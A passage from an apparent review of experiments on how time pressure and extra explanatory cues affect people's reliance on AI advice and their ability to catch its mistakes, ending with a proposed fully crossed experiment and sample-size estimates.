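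*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on experts doing the same task, examined cases where the AI's estimate resembled an expert's own mistaken one. Experts relied more on the AI when it agreed with them. Under time pressure, this tendency was weaker, but experts relied on the AI more overall.

### More explanations under a fixed limit

Unlike the experiments on time pressure and AI advice, which kept the amount of information the same, other experiments have varied the information under a fixed time limit. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training predict the moves of an AI system in a simple strategy game. After each of 14 predictions, they saw what the system had done. One group also saw maps of the objects that had most affected the system's choice,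 another saw bars showing its predicted gains and losses in points, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone had 12 minutes for the first prediction and 8 for each of the others.

People with both kinds of explanation ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 4% of their decisions, against less than 1% for everyone else. Anderson and colleagues also took the control group's average time and added the extra time that people had spent with the maps alone and with the bars alone. People who had both took longer than this total at every decision. Relating the two kinds of explanation to each other seems to have required extra effort, as in Pothos and colleagues' account, where the burden grows faster than the number of questions.

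In three situations, people with both explanations predicted the system's move least accurately and those with neither did best. One participant complained that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor for movement". Having both explanations also slowed people down, but when people described at the end how the system made its decisions, those with both did significantly better than those with neither.

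The experiment used only one set of time limits, so it can't show whether more time would have prevented the poor predictions. A limit of eight minutes is also generous, and most people met it. Participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that move, so any confusion had to come from earlier explanations they remembered. This suggests that memory problems or wrong conclusions about the system are a more likely cause than a lack of reading time. The task was also to predict what the system would do, which is different from noticing its mistakes.

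Mastrianni and colleagues found no harm from additional support in a more urgent task. They gave 35 doctors and other clinicians a limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians were right more often with a display that summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than with no AI support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no clear improvement, and neither display slowed them down. This is not a strong test of overload, because a summary of facts that clinicians are already hearing may reduce their load instead of adding to it.

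### How deadline experiments can mislead

None of these experiments varied both the amount of information and the deadline while measuring how often people caught an AI system's mistakes, so the interaction in the toy case remains untested. Even if an experiment found that interaction, the result could be misread.

The first risk is that a deadline may make people more willing to defer to the AI without making them worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, so experimenters need to include both.

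Deference can even produce a false interaction, in which a deadline appears to make extra cues more harmful. Suppose people with two cues catch 90% of mistakes without a deadline and people with eight catch 60%, perhaps because of a memory limit. A deadline then raises everyone's threshold for rejecting an answer by half a standard deviation, the unit in which *d'* is measured. Detection falls by 12 points to 78% with two cues, and by 20 points to 40% with eight. The deadline affected both groups equally, but the same shift in threshold changes a detection rate less when it starts near 90% than when it starts near 60%.

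Late answers can also distort the results. Suppose that 100 people see a mistake and 60 of them would catch it, but 20 of those 60 answer after the deadline because they need time to work out the right answer. An experimenter who discards late answers will report that 40 of 80 people, or 50%, caught the mistake, while one who counts late answers as failures will report 40%. If the 20 late answers instead come from confused people who would have missed the mistake, discarding them raises the rate from 60% to 75%. Atun and colleagues discarded about 1% of answers, too few to matter much, but the bias could be large when deadlines are tight. It would also be larger for people with more to read.

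An unchanged score is also ambiguous. If the extra cues are at the bottom of the page and the deadline arrives before anyone reaches them, accuracy will stay flat, but that doesn't show that people can handle the extra cues. Payne and colleagues' method of hiding each item until people uncover it shows which cues they reached, though it may encourage them to read one item at a time. Eye tracking interferes less. *A simple satisficing model* describes a study by Reutskaja and colleagues that used eye tracking to record the order in which people looked at options under a strict time limit, with a fine for being late. But neither method shows whether people used the cues they looked at.

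Comparing people who happen to answer quickly with those who happen to answer slowly is no substitute for setting deadlines. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, with advice from an AI system that was right on 28 of 40 cases. Some people could lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer to decide than the others but ended up with the wrong diagnosis more often when the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues found the opposite with mazes, where a higher bonus reduced overreliance.

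Johnson concludes that when the stakes were high, people deferred more to incorrect advice the longer they deliberated, but the published estimates suggest a weaker conclusion. When the stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct answer despite wrong advice, with odds about three times as high for each standard deviation of extra time. When the stakes were high, this advantage disappeared but did not clearly reverse. At either level of stakes, people probably take longer over cases they find difficult, so the time they choose to spend can't show what extra time would do for them.

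### A fully crossed experiment

A suitable experiment could use the apartment-price task or a similar one. Participants would see an AI system's answer and either two or eight cues about each case, always including the cue that exposes any mistake. The same mistakes would appear with both amounts of information, and they would be of many kinds, not just mistakes about apartments with extra bathrooms, as in the original study. The experimenter would set each person's deadline using a separate test of their reading speed.

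People who know the deadline in advance can plan to skip the least useful cues, as Oh's participants may have done. Ortega and Stocker did not tell people how long each puzzle would last, so participants couldn't choose a strategy to fit the time. Hiding the deadline gives a cleaner test of capacity, while announcing it is closer to most real work. Comparing sorted cues with shuffled ones would also help. If people are running out of time before they reach the important cue, sorting should remove the harm even under the short deadline.

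Giving some people a notepad would test for memory limits, and offering others a larger bonus would test for effort saving. Having another group answer before seeing the AI's answer would help to identify anchoring. A group with no AI would show how much the deadline harms people's own judgement, and so how much extra deference to the AI is reasonable.

The experiment would have to be large. It would need about 45 independent judgements of wrong AI answers in each of the four combinations of cues and deadlines to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as big as the one in the toy case. Detecting a 10-point interaction, which is probably more realistic, would take about 340 in each. The experiment would need even more if several judgements came from the same person or if the same few mistakes kept reappearing.
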